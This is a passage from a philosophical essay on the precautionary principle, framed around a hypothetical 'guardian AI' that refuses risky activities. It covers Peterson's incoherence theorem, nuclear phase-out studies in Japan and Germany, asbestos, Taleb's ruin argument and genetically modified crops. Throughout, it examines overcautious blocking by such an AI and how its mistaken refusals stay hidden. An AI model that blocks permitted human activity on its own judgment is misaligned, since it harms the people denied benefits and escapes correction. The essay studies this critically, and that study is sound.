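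Another weakness of the override is that it helps only applicants who have evidence. Sachs thinks strong precaution is most attractive where uncertainty about the harm is pervasive, but that is also where applicants are least able to overcome the presumption. The malaria vaccine's makers cannot prove that its benefits outweigh a pandemic risk nobody can estimate, so the guardian refuses it just as it would under the cruder rule. Sachs accepts that the principle shouldn't govern every risk a society faces and leaves legislators to choose where it applies, a choice somebody would also have to make for a guardian.

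In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel defends an interpretation of the principle meant to withstand the various controversies around it (La Vie des idées, 2016). He answers the paralysis argument with a consistency requirement, under which the standard of harm and evidence that calls for a precaution must not also rule that precaution out. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) quotes one of the standards Steel considers, which calls for phasing out or significantly restricting an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it can lead to a catastrophe.

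Suppose a guardian applies this standard to laboratories that study dangerous viruses. A leak could plausibly start a pandemic, so the standard calls for closing them. But if a natural virus then appeared, there might be nobody left who could develop a vaccine quickly, so closing the laboratories could plausibly lead to a catastrophe too. Closing them all therefore fails the consistency requirement. The guardian might instead move the riskiest work to a few isolated sites, provided that this could not plausibly lead to a catastrophe.

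Steel thus accepts that precautions must pass the test but denies that every option fails it. This is the most satisfying reply to Sunstein, because it doesn't ignore the harm that precautions do. It works only if the thresholds let at least one option pass. If the standard for a plausible mechanism is very low, the isolated sites will fail too, and the guardian will again have no option that passes. If the standard is high, the guardian will disregard many of the speculative dangers that made people want a strong principle.

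### Peterson's theorem

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to compare the options instead of testing them one at a time. Some people do this by reading the principle as maximin, though maximin can still leave ties. Sunstein replies that anyone who means maximin should defend it under that name. He adds that focusing on worst cases can draw resources toward the dangers people understand least, when it may be better to learn more about them.

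Martin Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, examined rules that rank options by how likely they are to end in disaster. Such rules avoid Sunstein's paralysis because the least dangerous option is still available. Peterson asked whether they fit with what else people expect of a rational decision. In his framework, a decision maker can rank outcomes by value and by likelihood without attaching numbers to either. She also classes some outcomes as fatal, which in the formal argument means only that they fall below a cut-off.

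Peterson proved two theorems. The first concerns a crude rule on which two acts are equally good if they are equally likely to be fatal. Suppose two treatments each kill one patient in ten, but the first cures most of the others and the second only eases their symptoms. The rule ranks the treatments as equal, although everyone would choose the first. A defender can easily avoid this result by letting other benefits break ties.

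The second theorem is harder to escape. It shows that four conditions cannot all hold:

- **Precaution.** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, the decision maker should prefer the other, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- **Archimedes.** If a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one more likely, some non-negligible reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for the change.
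- **Dominance.** The decision maker does not prefer an act if another would turn out at least as well whatever happens.
- **Total order.** She can rank any two acts. She never prefers each of them to the other, and if she prefers a first act to a second and the second to a third, she also prefers the first to the third.

A choice between two treatments shows the clash. The percentages only make it easier to follow, since Peterson's proof doesn't need them.

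| Treatment | Full recovery | Partial recovery | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 10% |

A patient who chooses B gives up a good chance of full recovery for a lower risk of death. According to the Archimedes condition, some reduction in the risk of death exactly makes up for this loss. Suppose that for this patient it is ten percentage points, so she is indifferent between A and B. But A is twice as likely to kill her, so if that difference is large enough, the precautionary condition requires her to prefer B, which contradicts her indifference. The same contradiction arises for any other reduction large enough for the precautionary condition to apply.

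Peterson considers the other three conditions reasonable, so he rejects precaution as a decision rule, though he allows that it might guide what people believe. Harris and Holm had already criticized a version of that idea, which says people should give evidence of harm more weight than it would otherwise deserve. Their objection seems sound for a guardian AI, because inflated estimates of danger would distort every decision that relied on them.

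### Boyer-Kassem's reply and Peterson's rejoinder

Boyer-Kassem does not dispute the proof, but he argues that Archimedes begs the question. The idea behind precaution is that some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit can compensate for a higher chance of them. Archimedes is the claim that such compensation is always possible, so a person who believes in precaution has no reason to accept it. Boyer-Kassem also doubts that all outcomes are comparable, since it may be impossible to balance an economic gain in one place fairly against deaths elsewhere.

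He objects to the precautionary condition itself because it depends only on the most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines a leaking nuclear power plant and two ways to repair it, either of which might kill the repair team. The first method would kill them in one situation, which has a probability of 20 per cent. The second would kill them in any of four situations, each with a probability of about 10 per cent. The second method is roughly twice as dangerous, but Peterson's condition recommends it because 10 per cent is lower than 20. Describing the four situations as one reverses the recommendation, although nothing about the plant has changed.

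Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes. Many writers think precaution matters most when nobody has such a list, as when chlorofluorocarbons unexpectedly damaged the ozone layer.

In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) argued that he could answer each objection. On the missing list, he pointed out that the theorem assumes nothing about what the decision maker knows, only that outcomes could in principle be ranked with more information. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, largely accepted this. Peterson also said the description with the merged situations was better, but according to Boyer-Kassem he didn't explain why. Peterson acknowledged that the intuition behind Archimedes is "at odds with the precautionary principle", but suggested that a similar theorem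 could cover outcomes that people cannot compare, which Boyer-Kassem doubted.

The philosopher Rush Stewart (2025) has since proved such a theorem in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. He dropped Dominance and Total Order and no longer required all outcomes or all likelihoods to be comparable. He also replaced Archimedes with a much weaker condition, which still conflicts with Precaution. It requires only that there be at least one pair of options, with the same possible outcomes, in which the option that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still an acceptable choice. Stewart's result also meets an objection from Steel, that any choice of the reduction in risk that exactly offsets a loss would be arbitrary, because the new condition requires no exact offset.

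Boyer-Kassem is right that none of this makes the principle contradict itself, since a guardian can consistently reject Stewart's condition. But Stewart's result makes clearer what such a guardian must accept. Suppose one vaccine would end malaria, with a 2 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and another would only reduce malaria, with a 1 per cent chance. If that difference counts as sufficient, the guardian must always reject the first vaccine, however many malaria deaths it would prevent, as long as those deaths don't themselves amount to a catastrophe. The same applies to every pair of options of this kind.

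Stewart explores a compromise that applies the two kinds of reasoning one after the other. The guardian would first collect every probability estimate that the evidence permits and keep each option that has the highest expected value on at least one of them, an idea he takes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. It would then use a more cautious rule to choose among the remaining options. It would refuse the contagious malaria vaccine only if refusal had the highest expected value on at least one permissible estimate of the pandemic risk.

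## When a precaution moves the danger elsewhere

A guardian AI can follow a rule consistently and still leave people worse off. Suppose a town closes any bridge that its engineers cannot show to be safe. One old bridge has a 1 in 400 chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse would kill about 40 people, so closing it saves an average of one life every ten years. But drivers now take a mountain road, where one of them dies every two years, so the closure leads to about five deaths for each one it prevents.

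This is risk-shifting, in which a precaution removes one danger and creates or enlarges another. It differs from Sunstein's paralysis argument, which concerns what the strong principle implies and would hold even if most precautions saved far more people than they killed. A better-drafted principle can escape paralysis, as Steel's does through its consistency requirement, but someone still has to measure how dangerous the mountain road is. Economists have tried to measure such dangers for two very large precautions, the closing of nuclear reactors in Japan and in Germany.

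### Japan after Fukushima

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in 2011, Japan stopped all its reactors and burned more fossil fuel instead, which made electricity more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, studied how the higher prices affected people's health. The price rise was exogenous, meaning that it came from the shutdown and not from households wanting more heating or people already getting sicker. If people then used less electricity and more of them died, the higher price was a plausible cause.

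Neidell and colleagues found that households used less energy when prices rose and that more people died in very cold weather. They compared these deaths with those from the accident. Nobody had yet directly attributed a death to the radiation, but projections gave an eventual total of 130, and an estimated 1,232 people had died as a result of the evacuation, which makes 1,362 in all. The researchers concluded that the higher prices probably killed more people than this within four years, or more than 340 a year.

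The four-year claim depends on extrapolating from the places studied to the whole country. Regions differ in climate, residents' ages and how people heat their homes, so deaths may not rise in proportion to population.

The comparison with the accident is also odd. Closing the reactors could only prevent future accidents, so the deaths from cold should be compared with the expected death toll of those accidents, which cannot be inferred from the toll of this one alone. About nine in ten of the accident's deaths came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. The comparison is therefore largely between the side effects of two precautions, although radiation might have killed many more people if everyone had stayed.

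Some of the deaths from cold might have been avoided even with the reactors closed, for instance if the government had paid for winter heating. The 2019 working paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, presented the deaths as evidence about the principle. The title of the version published in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2021 referred instead to the unintended effects of halting nuclear power production. The later title fits the evidence better, because the study measured the effects of one decision as one country carried it out.

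### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011 in response to Fukushima and planned to close the rest by 2022. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimated how German power stations would have operated if the reactors had kept running.

Deschenes (2022) explains the method in *Out of phase*. The three economists collected data on electricity production, prices and emissions from 2010 to 2019 and used them to train a machine-learning model. The model predicts each power plant's hourly output from demand, coal and gas prices, the supply of renewable power and the limits of the transmission grid. They then compared the closures as they happened with a scenario in which the reactors stayed open. The difference is their estimate of the closures' effects.

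Coal-fired plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after the economists allowed for faster investment in renewables. Air pollution from the coal plants killed people. An early version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), estimated that the phase-out cost roughly $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it due to 1,100 additional deaths a year. The published version gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from the higher risk of death.

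The early figures imply a value of about $7.6 million or more for each death, so the dollar total depends heavily on how economists price a life. The death count depends on the model rather than on that price. All the reactors were running only in 2010 and the first part of 2011, so the model's estimates for Germany with all its reactors running are based mostly on years when half the capacity was already gone.

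The result also depends on what replaced the reactors. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report by the campaign group WePlanet, estimates that the closures caused 19,200 premature deaths between 2011 and 2023, or roughly 1,500 a year. It assumes that coal supplied 98 per cent of the replacement power and gas the rest. Jarvis and colleagues found a large role for imports, some of which may have come from cleaner plants abroad.

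The benefits of the phase-out are harder to estimate than its costs, and Deschenes acknowledges that the accidents prevented and the nuclear waste avoided are hard to quantify. The published paper nevertheless concludes that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. If a serious accident would cost a hypothetical €400 billion, the closures would pay for themselves only if they prevented at least one such accident every 130 years on the low estimate of their cost, or every 50 years on the high one. On these figures, the precaution was a mistake if accidents would be much rarer than that.

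### Asbestos and the cost of waiting

Regulators also make the opposite mistake, which weakens the case these two studies make against precaution. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose first volume appeared in 2001, collects cases in which people warned of a danger and the authorities did too little.

Asbestos is among the worst cases of an ignored warning. Public debate about its dangers began as early as 1898. In 1906 a physician, Montague Murray, told a British committee about a patient who said that nine of his fellow workers had died. Nobody checked the claim or examined the surviving workers at the factory. Murray treated the absence of evidence of harm as evidence that there was no harm, which the European Environment Agency calls a common fallacy.

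The British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998. By then, according to the European Environment Agency, asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom, and past exposure was expected to cause 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years.

A Dutch estimate shows the harm of delay more directly. IBAS's *The Precautionary Principle* quotes the agency's report as saying that an asbestos ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 victims and 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. That is about 1,200 victims per year of delay, close to the German study's early figure of 1,100 deaths a year, in a country with about a fifth of Germany's population. The two numbers come from different methods, and not all asbestos victims necessarily died, but the comparison suggests that waiting too long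 can be at least as deadly as the wrong precaution.

Like the German study, the Dutch estimate compares the real world with an imagined one. Its result depends on what builders would have used instead of asbestos, since the substitutes might have been carcinogens too. The asbestos case also cannot show how often waiting is a mistake, because the early warning turned out to be right in every case in the first volume.

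### How many alarms were false

Finding out how often precaution goes wrong requires looking for false alarms as well. While preparing the first volume, the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. The second volume (2013) included a more thorough search. For its chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that someone had described as over-regulation.

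They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", meaning a probability of 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. Their list of 88 cases divides as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | People were exposed to a genuine hazard |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Scientists dispute the evidence, or have too little of it |
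| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Somebody raised an alarm, but no authority acted on it |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics considered one hazard and overlooked another |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Action against one risk could create a different one |
| False alarm | 4 | The suspected risk did not exist |

The four false alarms happened in the United States. The government warned consumers about saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in humans. It was slow to allow food irradiation, had farmers plant extra corn against a blight that did not return on a large scale, and vaccinated 40 million people in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The vaccination campaign did the most harm. By mid-December, the authorities had received reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among vaccinated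 people.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution where it is warranted. Their count supports a narrower claim, that most accusations of over-regulation don't hold up. They started from a list of complaints, not a sample of all precautions, so four in 88 is not the rate at which precautions fail. If all 32 unresolved cases proved harmless, the false alarms would number 36 of the 88. Among the cases with reasonably settled evidence, 28 were real risks and four were false alarms, a false-alarm rate of one in eight. Hansen and Tickner say that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

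The count has a more basic limit for risk-shifting, because a real risk can still be a bad reason for a ban. The list classes the case of the insecticide DDT and malaria as a real risk. This shows that DDT can do harm, but not that restricting it does less harm than the malaria that DDT would prevent. Hansen and Tickner also treat risk-risk trade-offs separately from false alarms. This is reasonable if the question is whether a danger existed, but it means that a precaution could kill more people than it saved without adding to their total of four false alarms.

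Hansen and Tickner's treatment of nuclear power shows the difficulty. They count it among the cases where critics defined the risk too narrowly, because the critics ignored radioactive waste and the cost of nuclear electricity. They also point out how uncertain the accident risk was. A 1975 report, which left out human error, put the chance of an accident like the one at the American plant Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor runs. But a wide definition of risk should also include the harm from the fuels people burn when they don't have reactors. Hansen and Tickner mention the critic John Graham's complaint that the United States had become dependent on fossil fuels, and never weigh the resulting pollution.

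They do describe a case in which regulators handled a trade-off well. Nitrites in cured meat can form carcinogens in the body, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. American regulators decided against a ban and in 1978 required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which hinders the formation of the carcinogens. Over about 20 years, the nitrite left in cured meat fell to a fifth of its earlier level, with no loss of protection against botulism. A regulator choosing only between a ban and permission would have missed this option.

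### What a ban hides

The evidence on both sides suffers from a selection problem, because a decision about an activity also determines what people can learn about it.

| | The activity is dangerous | The activity is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities permit it | People suffer harm, sometimes decades later | People enjoy the benefits |
| Authorities ban it | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |

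After a ban, people cannot tell from events whether it prevented a disaster or a cure. Suppose a guardian judges 100 activities, 10 of them dangerous, and blocks 8 of the dangerous ones and 22 of the harmless ones. The two dangerous activities it permits cause disasters, which investigators study, but nobody can tell the 22 mistaken refusals from the 8 correct ones. An inquiry that relied on visible failures would recommend more caution, even if the guardian was already far too cautious.

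Successful precautions also go unnoticed. If the American limits on nitrites spared some people cancer, none of them can know it, and estimating their number would require comparing what happened with what would have happened without the limits.

The German nuclear phase-out had hidden victims of another kind, people who died from air pollution. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of German residents supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests that this is partly because a nuclear accident is a visible danger, while a death from air pollution is hard to trace to any particular power station. But human agencies do not always lean toward caution. According to research cited by Hansen and Tickner, agencies tend not to respond to signs of harm because once an agency acknowledges a danger, the public expects it to act, and the affected industry may accuse it of creating hysteria.

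The nuclear studies could partly overcome the selection problem because the reactors had operated for years before they closed. Economists had records from before and after the closures, and data on the fuels that replaced nuclear power. They would have no such records for a ban on something that has never existed.

### The same trade without a comparison

A guardian AI would therefore have to forecast what people will do instead of a blocked activity, and the reactor studies suggest that much depends on this forecast. Germany replaced its reactors with coal and imports, while in Japan the harm came from higher electricity prices. A worldwide guardian could block the coal plants too, and if every country obeyed the same ruling on reactors, no country could import nuclear power from a neighbour. But blocking one dangerous substitute after another would leave people with less electricity at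 a higher price, and some would die of cold, as people did in Japan.

The guardian could estimate the consequences of its refusals with a model, much as Jarvis and his colleagues did. However, if the same model decided what to block, any error that led to a mistaken refusal would probably also make the refusal look right afterwards. Checking its forecasts against events would be of limited help, because only permitted activities produce events to check, and the guardian already considered those safe. Accurate forecasts for them are weak evidence that it judged the blocked activities correctly.

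One remedy would be to permit a random selection of borderline activities, or to let different regions follow different rules. People could then compare outcomes, as they now do between countries. This could work for a food preservative, where a mistake harms a limited number of people and regulators can reverse it, but not for the contagious malaria vaccine, which would spread beyond its test region.

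The guardian could measure part of the harm of refusing the vaccine. Doctors can count malaria deaths, and trials of an ordinary, non-contagious vaccine might indicate how many of them a contagious one would prevent. But the probability of the pandemic would remain unknown. Similarly, in the German case, economists could estimate the deaths from coal but not the accidents prevented. If the guardian counted only what it could measure, it would permit both the reactors and the vaccine, however dangerous they were. But it would refuse both if it gave the unmeasured danger unlimited weight, no matter how many people died as a result.

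Research whose uses nobody has yet imagined is harder still to judge, because neither the danger nor the lost benefit can be measured. Hansen and Tickner recommend that regulators plan from the start to re-evaluate their decisions as knowledge improves. A guardian could do the same by giving each refusal an expiry date. But if it had blocked the experiments along with the product, it would have the same evidence when the refusal expired.

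## Precaution limited to catastrophe

Under a catastrophic precautionary principle, a guardian lets precaution against unmeasured dangers override other considerations only where the possible harm is catastrophic or irreversible. It weighs costs against benefits everywhere else. In the hypothetical set of 100 proposals, the strong principle blocked 80 that were merely in dispute. If only 4 of those could plausibly cause a worldwide disaster, the narrower rule would block those 4, and the guardian would weigh the other 76 one by one.

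Limiting precaution to catastrophes also makes paralysis less common. A refusal may lead to many deaths, as refusing a malaria vaccine does, but it seldom threatens everybody, so the rule usually forbids only one of the two options. Its defenders still have to explain why the worst cases should have a separate rule. Some point to the lack of reliable probabilities, and others to the way a small risk accumulates when people take it repeatedly.

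### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Maximin is too timid to serve as a general rule, since it puts the traveller on the early train however rarely the late one fails. But the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that it is reasonable in certain circumstances. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he took three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and added a fourth:

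- nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are extremely insecure;
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The traveller choosing between an early and a late train meets none of Rawls's three conditions. She knows that the late train fails one time in twenty, she would like to save an hour, and she could live with missing the flight. Gardiner gives buying insurance as an everyday example that does fit. A homeowner pays a small premium to avoid a loss she could not bear, though the fit is imperfect because her insurer knows fairly well how often houses burn down.

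Climate change is his main example. *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (Gardiner, 2004) had already quoted the economist Thomas Schelling's estimate that cutting emissions would cost 2 per cent of national income for ever. Income per head in the United States would then double by 2062 instead of 2060. People who would barely notice a two-year delay have little to gain above the minimum.

Gardiner also gave reasons to distrust the detailed cost-benefit figures. Society will change unpredictably while climate change unfolds, and economists discount future losses, counting them for less the later they come. One critic calculated that at a discount rate of 5 per cent, a loss 500 years from now of all the real estate in Denmark, worth about $238 billion, would count as a loss of $6 today. A guardian that discounted at this rate would give almost no weight to an extinction five centuries away.

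The conditions don't settle the climate debate. Gardiner thinks that people who oppose climate precautions are really disputing whether the conditions hold, for instance whether the possible outcomes are unacceptable. The philosopher Mariam Thalos (2009), in *There is no core to precaution*, doubts that his principle matches what people think even about the central cases. She argues that no single decision rule can, and that several precautionary practices from navigation, used together, do better.

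### Extinction under Gardiner's conditions

Human extinction seems an ideal case for Gardiner's principle, but it clearly meets only one of Rawls's three conditions, that the outcome be unacceptable.

Reliable probabilities are available for only some threats. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has useful data on how often engineered viruses or superintelligent machines destroy a species. So a guardian would apply expected value to the asteroids and maximin to the machines, and might be stricter about the smaller danger because it understood that danger less well.

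*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak 2023) distinguishes two motives for precaution. Ambiguity-aversion means deciding as if the probabilities were unfavourable when nobody can assign precise ones. Risk-avoidance means giving the worst case extra weight, though not all the weight, even when the probabilities are known. An ambiguity-averse guardian would drop its special caution once it had good probability estimates, while a risk-avoidant one would keep it.

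The condition about small gains causes more trouble. Cutting emissions might delay prosperity by only two years, but refusing the contagious malaria vaccine would let people die, which is not a small loss. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aldred takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Extinction easily meets the condition on this reading, but the reading assumes that avoiding extinction outranks everything else, which defenders of the rule were supposed to show.

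Maximin also requires an option whose worst outcome is acceptable, and refusing a dangerous activity does not guarantee survival, because an asteroid or a natural pandemic could still kill everyone. If extinction is the worst outcome of every option, maximin does not favor any of them.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives a milder example. A lake seems to be dying, and the authorities can treat it with iron acetate, which would harm animals that drink from it. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment will save the lake, the lake will recover by itself, or it will die in any case. Hansson assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to the animals.

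| | Only treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst result of treating the lake is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so the maximin choice is to leave it untreated. Hansson regards this as the cautious choice. A guardian that applied maximin to an engineered plague would reject any defence that had a side effect and might fail.

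The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer a rule called minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest shortfall from the best possible result in the same scenario is smallest. Treating the lake is never more than 5 worse than the alternative, while doing nothing can be 7 worse, so the rule selects treatment. But it requires numerical values for the outcomes, whereas maximin requires only a ranking.

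### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a rule for catastrophes on different grounds. They start from a gambler who loses his whole fortune and cannot return to the table. They call such a loss ruin, which for humanity would mean something like extinction. Good and bad years can average out when people are able to recover from their losses, but no one recovers from ruin.

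If people take a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction once, their chance of surviving is 0.999. If they take it twice and the two risks are independent, their chance is 0.999 × 0.999. For n independent exposures, each with probability p of extinction, the chance of survival is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Times people take a 0.1 per cent risk | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
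| 5,000 | 0.7% |

The thousandth exposure is no more dangerous than the first, so anyone who accepted the first because a 0.1 per cent risk of ruin is small has the same reason to accept every later one. If they do, ruin eventually becomes almost certain. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

The arithmetic is right, but it does not fully support the conclusion. The chance of survival falls towards zero only if the risk keeps recurring and does not shrink fast enough. If people halved the risk each time, from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent and so on, the total would never exceed 0.2 per cent. It also matters whether a danger recurs in every period or comes only once. A thousand exposures, each with a one-in-a-million risk, add up to only about 0.1 per cent. The table therefore supports a limit on total risk,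 which a guardian could enforce while still permitting some risky activities.

Taleb and colleagues' second argument would rule out even a single exposure. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. Ruin is permanent, so they treat its harm as infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

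One objection is that the harm is not infinite. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, quotes the philosopher John Broome's remark that humans are "a finite species living on a finite planet", so there must be a limit to how bad anything that happens here can be. Treating the harm as infinite also gives poor guidance. If every option carries some risk of extinction, every option has an infinite expected loss, and a guardian could not prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction to a 50% chance.

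Taleb and colleagues argue more persuasively that people who distrust a forecast should expect a wider range of outcomes, both better and worse than predicted. The better outcomes don't compensate for the worse ones if those include ruin. So somebody who doubts climate models has a reason to want stronger limits on emissions, although doubters usually draw the opposite conclusion.

### Local and system-wide harm

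Taleb and colleagues limit their precautionary principle to harm that can spread through a whole system, and they also ask whether a single event can dominate the total harm. The principle doesn't forbid crossing a road. Doing so carries a risk of death, but they don't count that risk as ruin because one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to other pedestrians.

They illustrate this with weight and wealth. Weight has thin tails because no person weighs as much as ten average adults, so one more person hardly changes the total weight of a large crowd. Wealth has fat tails because one rich person can own more than the two billion poorest people together. Deaths from heart attacks have thin tails, since no single day could account for most of a year's deaths. Deaths from pandemics have fat tails, since one pandemic can kill more people than all the smaller outbreaks put together. The two distinctions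 give four cases.

| | Harm stays local | Harm can spread through the system |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, but people should calculate the risks |
| Fat tails | Safe with rigorous risk management | The precautionary principle applies |

Taleb and colleagues do not apply the principle to nuclear power in small amounts. An accident can do great damage, but the damage is local and engineers have studied it extensively, so governments can compare costs and benefits. On this view, the Japanese and German decisions to close reactors called for a cost-benefit analysis like those economists made afterwards. The principle would apply only if nuclear power became so widespread that the threat was no longer local.

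They exempt vaccination for a similar reason, since an ordinary vaccine affects only the person who receives it. But the contagious malaria vaccine would spread by itself, so one harmful mutation could reach everyone. It would belong in the bottom right corner of the table, and its makers would have to establish its safety with near-certainty.

The distinction also suggests measures other than a ban. Taleb and colleagues favour barriers that stop shocks from spreading, so that people can experiment locally and learn from local failures. A guardian could, for example, require a gene-edited mosquito to be sterile and then treat it as an ordinary risk. Taleb and colleagues are suspicious of countering a threat with new interventions, because these may create new system-wide risks.

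### The dispute over genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues apply their principle to genetically modified crops and call for severe limits on them. The crops can breed with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate the two. The crops also reach almost everyone's food, since in 2014 nearly 90 per cent of American corn and 94 per cent of soybeans were genetically modified. Traditional breeders change plants slowly and in many places, so a bad variety tends to die out where it began, whereas farmers plant an engineered variety over huge areas almost at once.

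In *Risky Business*, Read and Burnham defend a Philippine Supreme Court ruling that relied on the precautionary principle to act against genetically modified crops. They describe it as the first decision anywhere to use the principle as a decisive basis for such action. Scientists in the Philippines and the United States called the ruling "anti-science". Read helped develop the ruin argument, so this defence is not independent.

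Supporters of the crops say they could reduce hunger. Taleb and colleagues compare this to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad policy and note that the United States makes ethanol from more than 40 per cent of its corn, enough to feed two-thirds of a billion people. The comparison with roulette holds only if the crops could cause ruin. A famine is local by their standards, so once they classify the crops as a ruin risk, no number of hungry people could change their conclusion.

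Other critics point out that potatoes and tomatoes spread from the Americas to Europe without disaster. Taleb and colleagues reply that surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the gun is safe. That is true of one round, but a thousand uneventful rounds would show that the risk per round is far below one in six. Taleb and colleagues rely on this kind of evidence when they argue that nature's trillions of small variations are safe because life has survived them. The record of crop transfers is much shorter, but it is still some evidence of safety.

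They also reject the complaint that they aren't biologists, arguing that an expert on roulette odds doesn't need to know carpentry. But someone has to inspect the wheel before the odds are worth calculating. Probability theory alone can't show whether a modified gene can do harm everywhere, because that depends on plants, soil and digestion.

This weakness affects the principle itself as well as its use on crops. Taleb and colleagues think analysts can recognize a system-wide risk from how connected the system is, without knowing exactly what would go wrong. By that test, a new food additive or internet protocol could also count as a system-wide risk. A guardian that took the test literally would block a large share of successful inventions, since these tend to spread.

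### Sunstein's change of emphasis

Cass Sunstein, who argued that the strong principle forbids everything, accepts a narrower rule for catastrophes. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he proposed an anti-catastrophe principle for potentially catastrophic risks to which officials cannot assign probabilities. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) he argued that maximin may be justified when officials lack important information and the worst case is disastrous enough.

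Sunstein repeated his original argument in 2008, but it is compatible with the narrower rule because that rule ranks options by their worst cases instead of forbidding every option with a risk. The rule also requires officials to consider what a precaution costs and whether it might itself cause a catastrophe.

Sunstein also argues for caution where harm is irreversible because of what economists call option value. People who clear a rain forest lose every other use they might have found for it, but if they leave it standing, they can still clear it later. When they expect to learn more, keeping the choice open is worth something even if they don't mind risk.

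For the contagious vaccine, this argument favours waiting, because the guardian can still approve it next year but can never recall it once it is released. The value of waiting depends on how much anyone can learn about the vaccine without releasing it. Waiting can also close off choices, as Chisholm and Clarke point out about greenhouse gases, which stay in the atmosphere for a century or more.

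### Rival catastrophes

A rule for catastrophes has to specify which possibilities count. If every imaginable disaster counted, a guardian could block something as ordinary as a new bicycle. Hopster collects several philosophers' versions of the necessary filter. Gardiner restricts the principle to realistic outcomes, Henry Shue proposes an "anti-paranoia requirement", and J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson require that a risk not be de minimis, a legal term for too small to matter.

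A de minimis rule needs at least a rough probability, so it is hard to combine with Gardiner's principle, which is for situations without reliable ones. Resnik's plausibility test avoids this problem because it needs no probability. Some writers argue that once a very grave harm passes such a test, its probability hardly matters. This view, which is close to that of Taleb and colleagues, makes decisions depend heavily on the experts who judge plausibility.

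Neil Manson argued that the rule defeats itself without a strict filter on which possible catastrophes count. He considered a "catastrophe principle" that requires precautions against any possible catastrophe, however unlikely. Any precaution could itself lead to catastrophe in the long run, so the principle both requires and forbids it. Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite, has the same form and the same flaw, since God might severely punish people who adopt beliefs out of fear of future harm.

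Defenders can dismiss the threat of a vengeful God because no evidence supports it. They have more difficulty when both catastrophes are plausible. A ban on superintelligent AI, for example, might save people from machines or leave them defenceless against an engineered virus. Both views have serious supporters, and a standard of evidence strict enough to exclude one would probably exclude the other.

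The guardian would then have to compare how likely the two catastrophes are. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, argues that people can often do this without exact probabilities. Someone considering cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight might not know the chance of a climate catastrophe or of an unforeseen side effect, but could still judge that the plan lowers the first chance by more than it raises the second. Such judgements may rest on incomplete models and expert opinion. They are better than nothing, but in the dispute over superintelligence the experts disagree about this comparison too.

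### Ranking catastrophe above everything else

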